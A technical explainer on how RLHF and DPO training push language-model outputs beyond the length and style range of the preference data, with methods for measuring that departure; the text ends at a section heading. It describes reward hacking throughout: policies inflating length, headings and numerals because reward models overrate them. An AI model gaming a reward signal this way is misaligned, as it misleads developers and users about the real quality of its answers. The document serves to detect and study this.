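# Detecting When a Language Model's Outputs Exceed the Length and Style Range of Its Preference Data

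## How training on a reward model moves outputs beyond what annotators compared

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these labels to score any response. Further training then adjusts the language model to produce responses that score highly. The score replaces human judgement, which would cost too much to collect for every response.

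Annotators judge responses within a limited range of lengths and styles, but a reward model can score any text, including an answer five times longer than anything in its training data. Scores outside that range are extrapolations. Training can push a language model's outputs outside the range because longer or more stylised answers often score well, and the score doesn't indicate whether an output is beyond what annotators judged.

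### From comparisons to a score

Preference data consists of prompts, paired responses and labels. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected an early and well-documented set of 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. For each post, they took summaries from several sources, including their own models and the post's human author, and hired labellers to pick the better of two. They kept only posts whose human-written summary was 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). A reward model's annotated range for length covers the lengths with plenty of examples in its training data, and in this case that range is narrow.

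Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If responses A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

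The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes none of the predicted preferences, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that it doesn't change the best policy either. A reward of 4 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another response to the same prompt.

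### Three ways of using the score

Researchers call the language model in training the policy, and the model from which that training starts the reference policy. The reference policy has usually already learned from example responses. Reinforcement learning, most often with an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO), then seeks the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

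The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference policy's. It is zero when the two agree and is measured in nats. The coefficient β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues already recognized the problem of extrapolation. They used the penalty to keep outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, and also to deter the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response.

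Best-of-n sampling is simpler than reinforcement learning. The developer samples n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing any weights. The usual formula for the KL divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Best-of-n can only return responses that the reference policy already produces occasionally, so its outputs exceed the annotated range only as far as the reference policy's own samples do, a limit that reinforcement learning doesn't have.

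Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the penalised objective has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y the response, and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains, β times the log ratio of policy to reference probability, is DPO's implicit reward, and developers can fit it to the preference data directly. The same drift appears without an explicit reward model: Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that plain DPO doubled the average length of answers. They also found only a weak correlation between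 length and KL divergence, so a modest KL figure is no assurance about length.

### How a slight preference becomes a slope

Annotators only mildly prefer longer responses. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the longer response won in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (long answers to open questions), 59.6% in Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as labels) and 63.1% in RLCD (synthetic dialogue). In the two datasets that Park and colleagues measured, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for rejected ones in the first, and 37.9 against 35.2 in the second.

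Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 55.7% win rate for the longer answer corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23. Suppose, for illustration, that the two answers typically differ by 50 tokens and that the reward model learns a linear relationship between length and reward. Each extra token then adds about 0.0046 to the reward.

With that line as the reward and β = 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used, the formula for the best policy greatly amplifies the preference for length. If one answer is 50 tokens longer than another and the reference policy produces both equally often, the best policy produces the longer one exp(0.23/0.04), or roughly 300, times as often, although annotators preferred it at odds of only about 1.26 to 1. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but every step pushes in this direction. As typical answers grow, the policy samples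 still longer ones, the reward model scores those higher again, and the process repeats. On the same straight line, an answer 1,000 tokens longer than its rival should win 99% of the time, even though no annotator ever compared such a pair.

A reward model's scores can rise more steeply with length than the labels warrant. Singhal and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.72 between length and reward among eight answers to the same WebGPT prompt. They traced this to how reward models learn. The model's predictions were close to even on most training pairs, and its confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly followed length. PPO then raised the average length of WebGPT answers from 100 tokens to 230. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same length bias in 2020. They asked labellers to improve summaries with minimal edits. When the edits made a summary shorter, other people preferred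 the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

Inside the annotated range, more labels can correct such a slope. Beyond it they have no hold. Imagine a dataset in which no response exceeds 300 tokens, and two reward functions that agree up to that point. One keeps rising; the other turns down at 301. Both fit every label equally well, so the choice between them falls to the way the network happens to generalise. (Several reward models may generalise differently, which is the reason for comparing the scores of an ensemble.)

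*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example for DPO with three possible responses. One label prefers the first response to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and no pair includes the third. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two minimises the loss, but so does a policy that puts all its probability on the third.

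A reward model can extrapolate correctly, since it starts from a pretrained language model that already contains knowledge about text. A reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on Reddit summaries agreed with labellers on news summaries 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other. But training favours unfamiliar responses with high scores, so it selects for those that the reward model overrates. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how optimization changes the distribution of responses, and therefore where the reward model must extrapolate.

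### Overoptimization and its law

Overoptimization occurs when further training raises the reward model's score (the proxy reward) while true quality stalls or falls. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data but not on new data. Stiennon and colleagues observed overoptimization in summaries evaluated by human judges. Light optimization against an early reward model improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to human preference.

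Human labels are too expensive for tracing such a curve in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters play the human. Its score was the gold reward, true quality by definition. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used these to train much smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised policies against the proxies and read off both rewards along the way. The proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward rose and then fell, and for reinforcement learning it followed

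R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gain over the starting policy. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve, and this β has nothing to do with the KL penalty.

The derivative, R′(d) = α − β log d − β, is zero at log d = α/β − 1. The second derivative, −β/d, is negative, so this point is a maximum, with height β exp(α/β − 1). The gain returns to zero at log d = α/β, where d is e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value there. Beyond that point, the policy is worse than before training. With α/β = 3, for example, the gain peaks at a KL divergence of about 55 nats and returns to zero at about 400. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold for the first small steps. For best-of-n, the fitted form was R(d) = d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β).

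Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn, and so most of the β term, to outputs leaving the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. This is their interpretation, but they had also seen optimised policies give very long answers where a short one would have been better. Larger proxies had a smaller β and so a later peak. In their runs, a KL penalty gave no extra gold reward at a given distance and acted much like stopping early. Finding the peak requires a gold measure, which in real training means fresh human judgement.

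The 2022 experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation, but later work has found the same rise and fall. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) fitted the same law to DPO and two related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models to write stories, using judges that compare two stories and write a verdict. In one run, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 Elo points and ended at 501. Other runs ended near their peaks. The timing and size of the fall depended on the judge and on the size of the policy.

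A reexamination from September 2026 adds the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed. Their proof rests on two ceilings. Moving K nats from the reference policy can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations of reward. And M comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses, the best of which exceeds the average by an amount that grows only as √(log M). It follows that the KL budget should grow like log M: ten times the data justifies about 2.3 more nats.

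Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square-root-log curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a plain log M fitted about as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, without training a policy or using human labels. Every candidate came from the same reference policy that had supplied the comparisons, so this was a mild test of what happens outside the compared range. In their theory, a response that nobody compared has only average expected reward, but a real reward model whose scores rise with length may give a very long one a high score.

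### Rare, out of range and bad

Three properties of a response are easy to run together. A response is rare if the preference data contain few others like it. It is out of range if a particular feature, such as its length, takes a value that the data barely cover for that kind of prompt. It is bad if a competent judge with enough time would rate it poorly. Suppose a dataset holds summaries of up to 60 tokens and how-to answers of up to 400:

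| Response | Rare? | Out of range in length? | Bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350-token how-to answer, clear and correct | No | No | No |
| 350-token how-to answer that repeats its one point | No | No | Yes |
| 350-token answer on restoring a harpsichord, correct | Yes | No | No |
| 350-token summary of a one-paragraph post | Not by length alone | Yes, for a summary | Almost certainly |
| 1,200-token guide to a repair that needs every step | Yes | Yes | No |
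| 1,200-token guide padded out from 300 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The preference data alone are enough to fill in the first two columns. The third requires judging quality, and length is a poor substitute for that. The policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained learned to write longer summaries, but even after a correction for length, people preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

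A high gold reward also doesn't prove that outputs are good when their style has shifted. In one setting studied by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the policy's outputs began with the same line when its gold reward peaked. Their gold model was trained on human-written Reddit stories, so it was also extrapolating when it gave these outputs high scores. In 80 pairs of stories from this setting and one other, a different judge preferred the story from the policy with the higher gold reward 42 times.

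## Recording the annotated range and measuring departure from it

To judge whether a response is out of range, a developer needs a record of what the preference data contain. A script can make this record without new labels by measuring a few features of every response in the reward model's training data. It then measures the same features in samples from the policy. The main difficulties are the bookkeeping and the choice of baseline.

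### Choosing the features

The first feature to record is length in tokens, because training inflates it more reliably than any other. Three other measures capture much of the remaining surface drift and can be computed without a model. The first is the number of list items and headings per 100 tokens. The second is the share of a response's five-word sequences that also occur in the prompt, which measures copying. This share is close to 1 for a summary that lifts whole sentences and close to 0 for a paraphrase. The third is the number of numerals per 100 words, which rises when a policy learns to produce precise-looking figures because they score well.

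Style features are better recorded as rates than as counts, because a policy that only doubles the length of its answers will also double its headings, and a raw count would register the same change twice. For features that most responses lack, a yes-or-no flag is enough. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) recorded length as a token count but list formatting only as present or absent. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) covers seven patterns: length in words, bold type, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone. Human annotators and GPT-4 both favoured five of them, but only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links, so the record should also include who or what supplied the labels.

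Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, require that no feature on the list be redundant given the others. Characters, words and tokens, for example, count as one feature. Features that are only correlated are still worth keeping, as their main experiment shows. They trained a small Llama model with a penalty for every token, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt. Responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open trivia questions, while its multiple-choice accuracy held. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change. Someone tracking only length would have concluded that the penalty worked and missed these side effects. The paper recommends reporting drift in length, confidence and sycophancy (excessive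 agreement with the user) together, although confidence and sycophancy are harder to measure than features a simple script can count.

### Recording the range

The record should describe the data the reward model trained on, after any filtering or augmentation. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started from a public mixture of 700,000 pairs in which the preferred response was longer about 60% of the time. They then added pairs in which an on-topic response was preferred to one written for a different prompt, and pairs of two off-topic responses marked as ties. In the resulting 2.4 million examples, preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths. Such augmentation also widens the range for each type of prompt. For example, a 400-token how-to answer may appear under a request for a summary, though never as a good answer to it.

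Statistics pooled across all the data can mislead, so the developer should keep a separate record for each type of prompt and, within each type, for preferred and rejected responses. Each record should include the median, the 1st, 5th, 95th and 99th percentiles, the mean and the standard deviation (SD). In the mixture that Liu and colleagues used, preferred responses were clearly longer on average in three of the eight sources (SHP, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), which together made up more than half of the data. UltraFeedback alone supplied 340,000 pairs, so a percentile computed over the whole mixture mostly reflects UltraFeedback. A 350-token summary of a one-paragraph post would also seem ordinary in a pool that includes how-to answers. Only five of 500 responses lie above the 99th percentile, so the 95th is safer for small groups.

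The measured range also depends on which text the script counts. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives mean lengths for Anthropic's dialogue data of 956 characters for preferred responses and 940 for rejected ones. Park and colleagues measured 79.6 and 75.7 tokens in what should be the same data. English text averages about four characters per token, so 956 characters is about 240 tokens, three times Park and colleagues' figure. The most likely explanation is that the dataset stores each response together with the conversation before it, and one count included the earlier turns. The differences between preferred and rejected lengths support this. Both responses in a pair share the same earlier turns, so counting those turns doesn't change the difference, which is 16 characters (about four tokens) in the first source and 3.9 tokens in the second. A developer who built the annotated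 range from the longer count would not notice if replies grew to three times their usual length.

Responses in preference data have grown much longer since the early summarisation work, where they typically had fewer than 40 tokens. In *PIKA* (2025), a synthetic dataset, preferred responses average 5,343 characters (about 1,300 tokens) and rejected ones average 4,969. Most responses in *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) have between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, with rejected responses more common at the short end. Neither dataset gives an annotated range in the full sense. A reward model chose the preferred responses in *PIKA*, so the reliability of those choices depends on the lengths in that model's own training data. *Long-form RewardBench* takes its preferences from language model judges, and because it is a test set, it shows the lengths at which researchers have tested reward models. Those models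 may have trained on quite different lengths.

### Gaps within pairs

Reward models train only on differences between two responses to the same prompt, and a record of lengths alone omits those differences. If annotators compared pairs of 50-token answers for half of the prompts and pairs of 500-token answers for the other half, the recorded range would run from 50 to 500 tokens, but no label would compare a 50-token answer with a 500-token answer to the same prompt. The reward model would have to extrapolate to score one against the other, even though both lengths are common in the data.

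*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the gap between preferred and rejected responses matters. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After DPO training on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the rejected one had two, it averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. When both responses had three, the average barely changed, to 6.1. When the two-heading response was preferred over the three-heading one, it fell to 1.1. Training the model to imitate three-heading responses lowered it to 4.4.

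No response in these pairs had more than three headings. The range was almost the same whether the pairs compared three headings with two or three with three, but the outcomes differed by a factor of 13. The experiment is extreme, since every pair had the same gap in the same direction and there was nothing else to learn. In ordinary data, the gaps vary and often point the other way. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can't predict the direction or size of drift from the range alone.

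For a yes-or-no feature, the record of gaps is a table of four counts: pairs in which both responses have the feature, neither has it, only the preferred one has it, or only the rejected one has it. Bharadwaj and colleagues made such tables for 2,500 examples from the Skywork dataset, which many open reward models use. When only one response had list-style structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to reward differences of about 0.64 and 0.18. Pairs in which both responses or neither have the feature contribute nothing to such an estimate, so it helps to report how few pairs the estimate uses.

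For length, the developer should store the gap in tokens for every pair. The average gap follows from the two average lengths, but the spread doesn't. If preferred and rejected lengths have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, then

SD of the gap = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

In the Reddit TL;DR data, Park and colleagues measured standard deviations of 13.9 and 13.4 tokens for the lengths of preferred and rejected summaries. They didn't publish the correlation between the two lengths in a pair. The standard deviation of the gap would be 19.3 tokens with ρ = 0 and 13.7 with ρ = 0.5. The average gap is only 2.7 tokens, so annotators saw many pairs in which the longer summary was rejected, but few in which one summary was 40 tokens longer than the other.

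Preference data can clearly favor longer responses even when the average length gap is small. In *PIKA*, preferred responses are only 7.5% longer than rejected ones, but the longest of the five candidates for each prompt won 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

### Sampling each checkpoint

After recording the annotated range, the developer samples from each checkpoint of the policy, using the same prompts and sampling settings each time. If the prompts change between checkpoints, a harder batch of questions may look like drift. The developer should take the prompts from the same source as the preference data, with the same mix of prompt types, and keep them out of training. Singhal and colleagues used 500 held-out prompts for each dataset, and Park and colleagues sampled 256 answers per setting.

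A test of the reward model on held-out pairs can't replace these samples. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction of a bias from one that overcorrects or moves the bias to another feature. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response in the set. Those outcomes differ only in what the policy later writes. The paper surveys 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported the evidence needed to distinguish these outcomes.

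A limit on output length can hide how long a model's outputs would otherwise be. Singhal and colleagues stopped evaluation outputs at 256 tokens, and after PPO the answers to Stack questions averaged 257. Nearly every answer had reached the limit, so their natural length is unknown. For WebGPT, the limit during training was 156 tokens, but the trained policy averaged 230 when the evaluation allowed longer outputs. A log of training outputs alone would have shown lengths levelling off at 156. The limit for monitoring should be far above the 99th percentile of lengths in the data, and the developer should report the share of outputs that reach it.

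The annotated responses and the policy's outputs also have to be compared in the same units and on the same prompts. Liu and colleagues published histograms of their training data and their policies' outputs, but they measured the training data in tokens and reported average output lengths in characters, and the outputs answer a different set of prompts. The histograms are good evidence that one policy writes more than another. Best-of-8 selection from the same generator returned responses averaging 3,072 characters with the original reward model and 1,770 with the one trained on augmented data. Neither average shows how far the outputs are from the annotated range.

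### Five measures of departure

Let F(x) be the share of responses in the preference data with a feature value of at most x, and let G(x) be the corresponding share of the policy's outputs. F should include preferred and rejected responses, since the reward model trains on both.

The shift in mean is the policy's average minus the data's average, divided by the data's standard deviation. Lamparth and colleagues define drift similarly, as the change in a feature's average, but between two policies. Anyone can compute the shift in mean from published summary statistics, but it misses changes that cancel out, as can happen when half the outputs get longer and half get shorter.

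The tail share is the percentage of outputs above the data's 99th percentile, or 1 − G(q) where F(q) = 0.99. Without drift, it is about 1%. For a feature that training may suppress, the tail share is instead the percentage of outputs below the data's 1st percentile.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

KS = max |F(x) − G(x)|.

It runs from 0 to 1. A value of 0.3 means that for some length, the share of responses at or below it differs by 30 percentage points between data and policy. With 256 outputs and a large dataset, chance alone produces a distance above about 0.085 one time in 20. The Wasserstein distance is the area between the curves,

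W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx,

and for length it has a direct meaning: the average number of tokens by which one would have to lengthen or shorten the outputs to match the data.

These two distances differ greatly in their sensitivity to rare, extreme outputs. Suppose that 97% of a policy's answers match the data in length, at around 80 tokens, and 3% run to 5,000 tokens. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is at most 0.03, which is easy to overlook, but the Wasserstein distance is about 150 tokens, and the tail share rises from 1% to 4%.

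The last measure is the accuracy of a classifier trained to separate policy outputs from annotated responses. The developer trains it on half of the prompts and tests it on the other half, using equal numbers of outputs and annotated responses so that guessing gives 50%. With a single feature and a single cut-off, the classifier adds nothing to the KS statistic, because its best possible accuracy is (1 + KS)/2. It is useful for detecting unusual combinations of features that each look normal alone, such as long answers with few numerals. However, if people or other models wrote the annotated responses, a classifier may separate them from the reference policy's outputs almost perfectly before the policy's training begins, so the developer should also log the accuracy at step zero.

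Only the tail share measures whether outputs leave the annotated range. The other metrics measure how much outputs differ from the annotated data, which they can do without leaving its range. For example, a policy that wrote every Reddit summary in 38 tokens would have a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance above 0.5, and a classifier could easily identify its outputs, even though each summary would be of typical length.

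### What doubling means in two datasets

Park and colleagues found that DPO doubled the length of outputs relative to the preference data in both of their datasets. They compared histograms by eye and described the lengths as significantly out of distribution, but their summary statistics allow a closer comparison.

Preferred summaries in Reddit TL;DR averaged 37.9 tokens with a standard deviation (SD) of 13.9, so doubling the average length is a shift of 2.7 SD. Preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogue data averaged 79.6 tokens with an SD of 74.0, so doubling is a shift of 1.1 SD. Including rejected responses, the shifts are 2.9 and 1.1 SD. The same proportional growth took the summaries far outside the lengths common in their data, while many of the dialogue answers stayed within the common range.

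Standard deviations are a poor way to measure departure in the dialogue data, however, because a minority of long responses pulls the mean well above the median of 57 tokens. A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation would give 14% of responses a negative length and put the 99th percentile at about 252 tokens. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of length is normally distributed, is more realistic. Fitted to the mean and median, it predicts a standard deviation of 78, close to the measured 74, and a 99th percentile of about 380 tokens. The fit is rougher for the Reddit summaries, with a predicted standard deviation of 12.5 against the measured 13.9.

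The following figures are illustrative estimates. They use the fitted curves for preferred responses and assume that training doubled every length. The raw lengths would give the percentiles directly.

| Measure | Reddit TL;DR | Anthropic dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in mean | 2.7 SD | 1.1 SD |
| 99th percentile of the data | 76 tokens | 380 tokens |
| Share of outputs above it | 43% | 7% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | 0.72 | 0.33 |
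| Wasserstein distance | 38 tokens | 80 tokens |
| Best accuracy of a classifier using length | 86% | 66% |

The Wasserstein distance ranks the two cases in the opposite order from the other measures, because it is in tokens and the dialogue answers were already longer. It works well for tracking one dataset over time, but comparing datasets requires dividing it by some measure of spread.

Quantiles are also less sensitive to a few odd records. Suppose one in 200 responses in the dialogue data were a stray 2,000-token transcript. The standard deviation would rise from 74 to about 154 tokens, and the same doubled outputs would be only 0.45 SD from the mean instead of 1.1. The median would move by less than a token. The 99th percentile would rise from about 380 to 467, a far smaller change than in the standard deviation, though still large enough that the data should be clean. Taking logarithms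 of length before computing a shift in mean gives much the same protection.

### Why the reference policy is the wrong baseline

Training logs usually show how far outputs have moved from the reference policy, which has no necessary connection with the lengths that annotators judged. Singhal and colleagues used publicly available fine-tuned models as reference policies, and the average lengths in tokens show how far apart the two baselines can be:

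| Dataset | Preference data | Reference policy | After PPO | Ratio to reference policy | Ratio to preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 169 | 100 | 230 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Stack | 236 | 203 | 257 (at the limit) | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| RLCD | 45 | 59 | 94 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

WebGPT has the worst length problem when length is measured from the reference policy, but RLCD has the worst when it is measured from the preference data. In WebGPT, the reference policy's answers were 69 tokens shorter than the average annotated answer, so more than half of the 130-token increase brought outputs closer to that average. An alarm on growth from the reference policy would have gone off while outputs were moving toward lengths where the reward model was more reliable. In RLCD, the reference policy already exceeded the data's average by 14 tokens before any reinforcement learning. A log that measured only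 growth from the reference policy would have omitted those 14 tokens, which were more than a quarter of the eventual 49-token excess.

A distance doesn't show whether outputs are longer or shorter than the data. As WebGPT outputs grew from 100 tokens, their Wasserstein distance from the data would first have fallen and then risen. Plotting the median length alongside the distance shows the direction of the difference. The averages also don't show how many outputs left the annotated range, since that depends on the spread of lengths in each dataset.

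Newer models still show length growth of this size. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3 models with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2, a widely used open reward model. The 8-billion-parameter model's average response on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark rose from 1,171 tokens before training to 2,343 after. On AlpacaEval, its average rose over training from 778 to 1,670, and the 4-billion-parameter model's rose even more, from 737 to 1,993. An average of 2,343 tokens is above the length range of most of *Long-form RewardBench*, which at least suggests that researchers have tested reward models less at such lengths. Establishing that the outputs were out of range would require the length distribution of the reward model's own training data for similar prompts.

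The reference policy is still worth measuring because doing so distinguishes drift caused by training from a mismatch that existed beforehand, and the two need different remedies. If the reference policy already writes outside the annotated range, the developer needs either preference data for the policy's own responses or a different starting model before training begins.

### KL divergence and length

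KL divergence, the distance that developers most often log, shares this baseline problem. It also correlates weakly with length. Park and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, with and without a separate length penalty on each token. Models trained with the length penalty and a weak KL penalty (β = 0.05) wrote answers of the same average length as models trained with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.5) and no length penalty, but their KL divergence and win rates were significantly higher.

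The timing of the KL divergence was also uninformative, because most of the change in length came before the divergence was large. In a run on the dialogue data, plain DPO's answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising.

A short calculation shows why this is possible. The KL divergence between two policies is at least as large as the divergence between their length distributions alone. If lengths are log-normal and the logarithm of length has standard deviation σ, doubling every length requires a divergence of at least

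(log 2)² / (2σ²).

With the values fitted above, and a reference policy that matches the data in length, the minimum divergence needed to double the length is 2.3 nats for the Reddit summaries and 0.36 nats for the dialogue data. Best-of-16 sampling, which few developers would consider aggressive, already has a divergence of about 1.8 nats, so a policy could in principle double the length of its dialogue answers with a fifth of that divergence. There is no upper limit on the divergence of a policy that keeps every answer at its old length. It can reach hundreds of nats through drastic changes in wording, tone or factual claims.

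## How the link between reward and length changes outside the range

Published measurements don't support using a drop in the correlation between reward and length as a sign of overoptimization in general. The correlation is supposed to start out strongly positive, then flatten or even turn negative once training has gone too far. If this were reliable, a developer could track the correlation instead of paying for human judgements. But in the most direct comparison, the correlation was stronger on the policy's own outputs than on the annotated data. The correlation can also fall for reasons unrelated to overoptimization.

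Three relationships with length are easy to confuse here:

- **Proxy reward against length** shows how the reward model scores longer and shorter responses.
- **Gold reward or human preference against length** shows whether longer responses are actually better.
- **Length against training step** shows how fast outputs grow.

The relationship between average length and average gold reward across checkpoints can differ from the relationship between length and reward model score for answers to the same prompt. Suppose a chart plots each checkpoint's average gold reward against its average length. If outputs keep growing after gold reward peaks, the line turns down. The proposed sign concerns how the reward model would score a long and a short answer to the same prompt, which the chart doesn't measure.

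### Proxy reward and length in explicit reward models

Singhal and colleagues found within-prompt correlations between reward and length of 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.67 for RLCD and 0.55 for Stack. Comparing responses to the same prompt is the right choice, because only differences between such responses affect training. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) also reports a strong correlation, across 4,000 outputs of a fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning.

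These correlations depend heavily on the preference data. Singhal and colleagues removed preference pairs until the longer answer won half the time at every length difference. This lowered the correlation to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack, but only to 0.62 on RLCD. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so it had learned little besides length. Their reward model for harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3, perhaps because a short refusal is usually harmless. A negative correlation can therefore exist before any policy is trained against the reward model.

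Recent reward models show this more clearly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. For each grade-school maths question, they prepared a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias would rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not it was padded. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, ranked the correct answer higher more often when it was padded. Several newer models ranked it higher less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

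One of these overcorrected models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still has a positive rank correlation of 0.27 between length and reward on RewardBench 2, a standard test set. The two results are compatible because longer responses in RewardBench 2 also differ in content and answer different prompts, whereas the maths test changes little except the padding.

Correlations between reward and length within prompts are now small as well. Fein and colleagues sampled 64 candidate answers per prompt from the AlpacaEval benchmark and found an average absolute correlation of 0.10 across the five models. But a low correlation on such samples gives little assurance that outputs won't grow longer during training. When Li and colleagues trained policies against a reward model from the same Skywork family, the policies' outputs roughly doubled in length.

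### The contrary pattern in DPO

In the same way, Park and colleagues regressed DPO's implicit reward, a scaled log ratio of policy to reference probability, on length for policies trained with β = 0.1. On the annotated responses, implicit reward had little or no correlation with length, and the correlation was negative with a strong length penalty, so a check on the preference data alone would have found almost no length bias. On answers that the policies wrote themselves, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in implicit reward (correlations of about 0.55 to 0.68), even for policies trained with a length penalty.

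But some of this increase comes from how the implicit reward is defined. The log ratio for a response is a sum with one term per token. When the policy writes the response, the expected value of each term, given the text so far, is a KL divergence and so can't be negative. The sum therefore tends to grow with length, even if only the policy's word choice has changed. On annotated responses, which the policy didn't write, the terms can also average below zero.

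A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose each token adds 0.03 nats on average, with a variance of 0.06 (for small changes in a policy, the variance is about twice the mean). Suppose also that responses average 150 tokens with a standard deviation of 75. The variance due to length is 0.03² × 75², or about 5.1, and the remaining variance is 0.06 × 150 = 9. Length then accounts for 36% of the total variance, even though this hypothetical policy has no bias toward longer answers. Park and colleagues' policies wrote much longer answers, so their length bias was real, but the 30% to 46% figure is a poor measure of its size. Explicit reward models don't have this problem.

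Rafailov and colleagues extended the analysis in their 2024 work on overoptimization. For Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts, they fitted

log(π/π_ref) = γ × length + error

to each model's own responses to held-out prompts, with a separate fit for each model size and checkpoint. Length explained much more of the variance for the smallest model than for the larger two. It also explained more when the KL budget was tight, at every model size. Their hypothesis is that a policy with limited capacity, whether from few parameters or from a small KL budget, relies more on simple features such as length.

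The built-in effect may contribute to the model-size result, because the smallest model moved furthest from its reference policy under the same penalty. It can't easily explain the KL-budget result. In the calculation above, length explains a larger share of the variance as divergence per token rises, but Rafailov and colleagues found a larger share at small budgets.

Their result is also the closest published support for flattening, because length explained less of a policy's implicit reward the further the policy was allowed to move. But they plotted R², the share of variance explained, without the slopes γ. R² falls if the slope shrinks, but also if lengths become more uniform or other features vary more.

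### Why a correlation can fall while the slope stays the same

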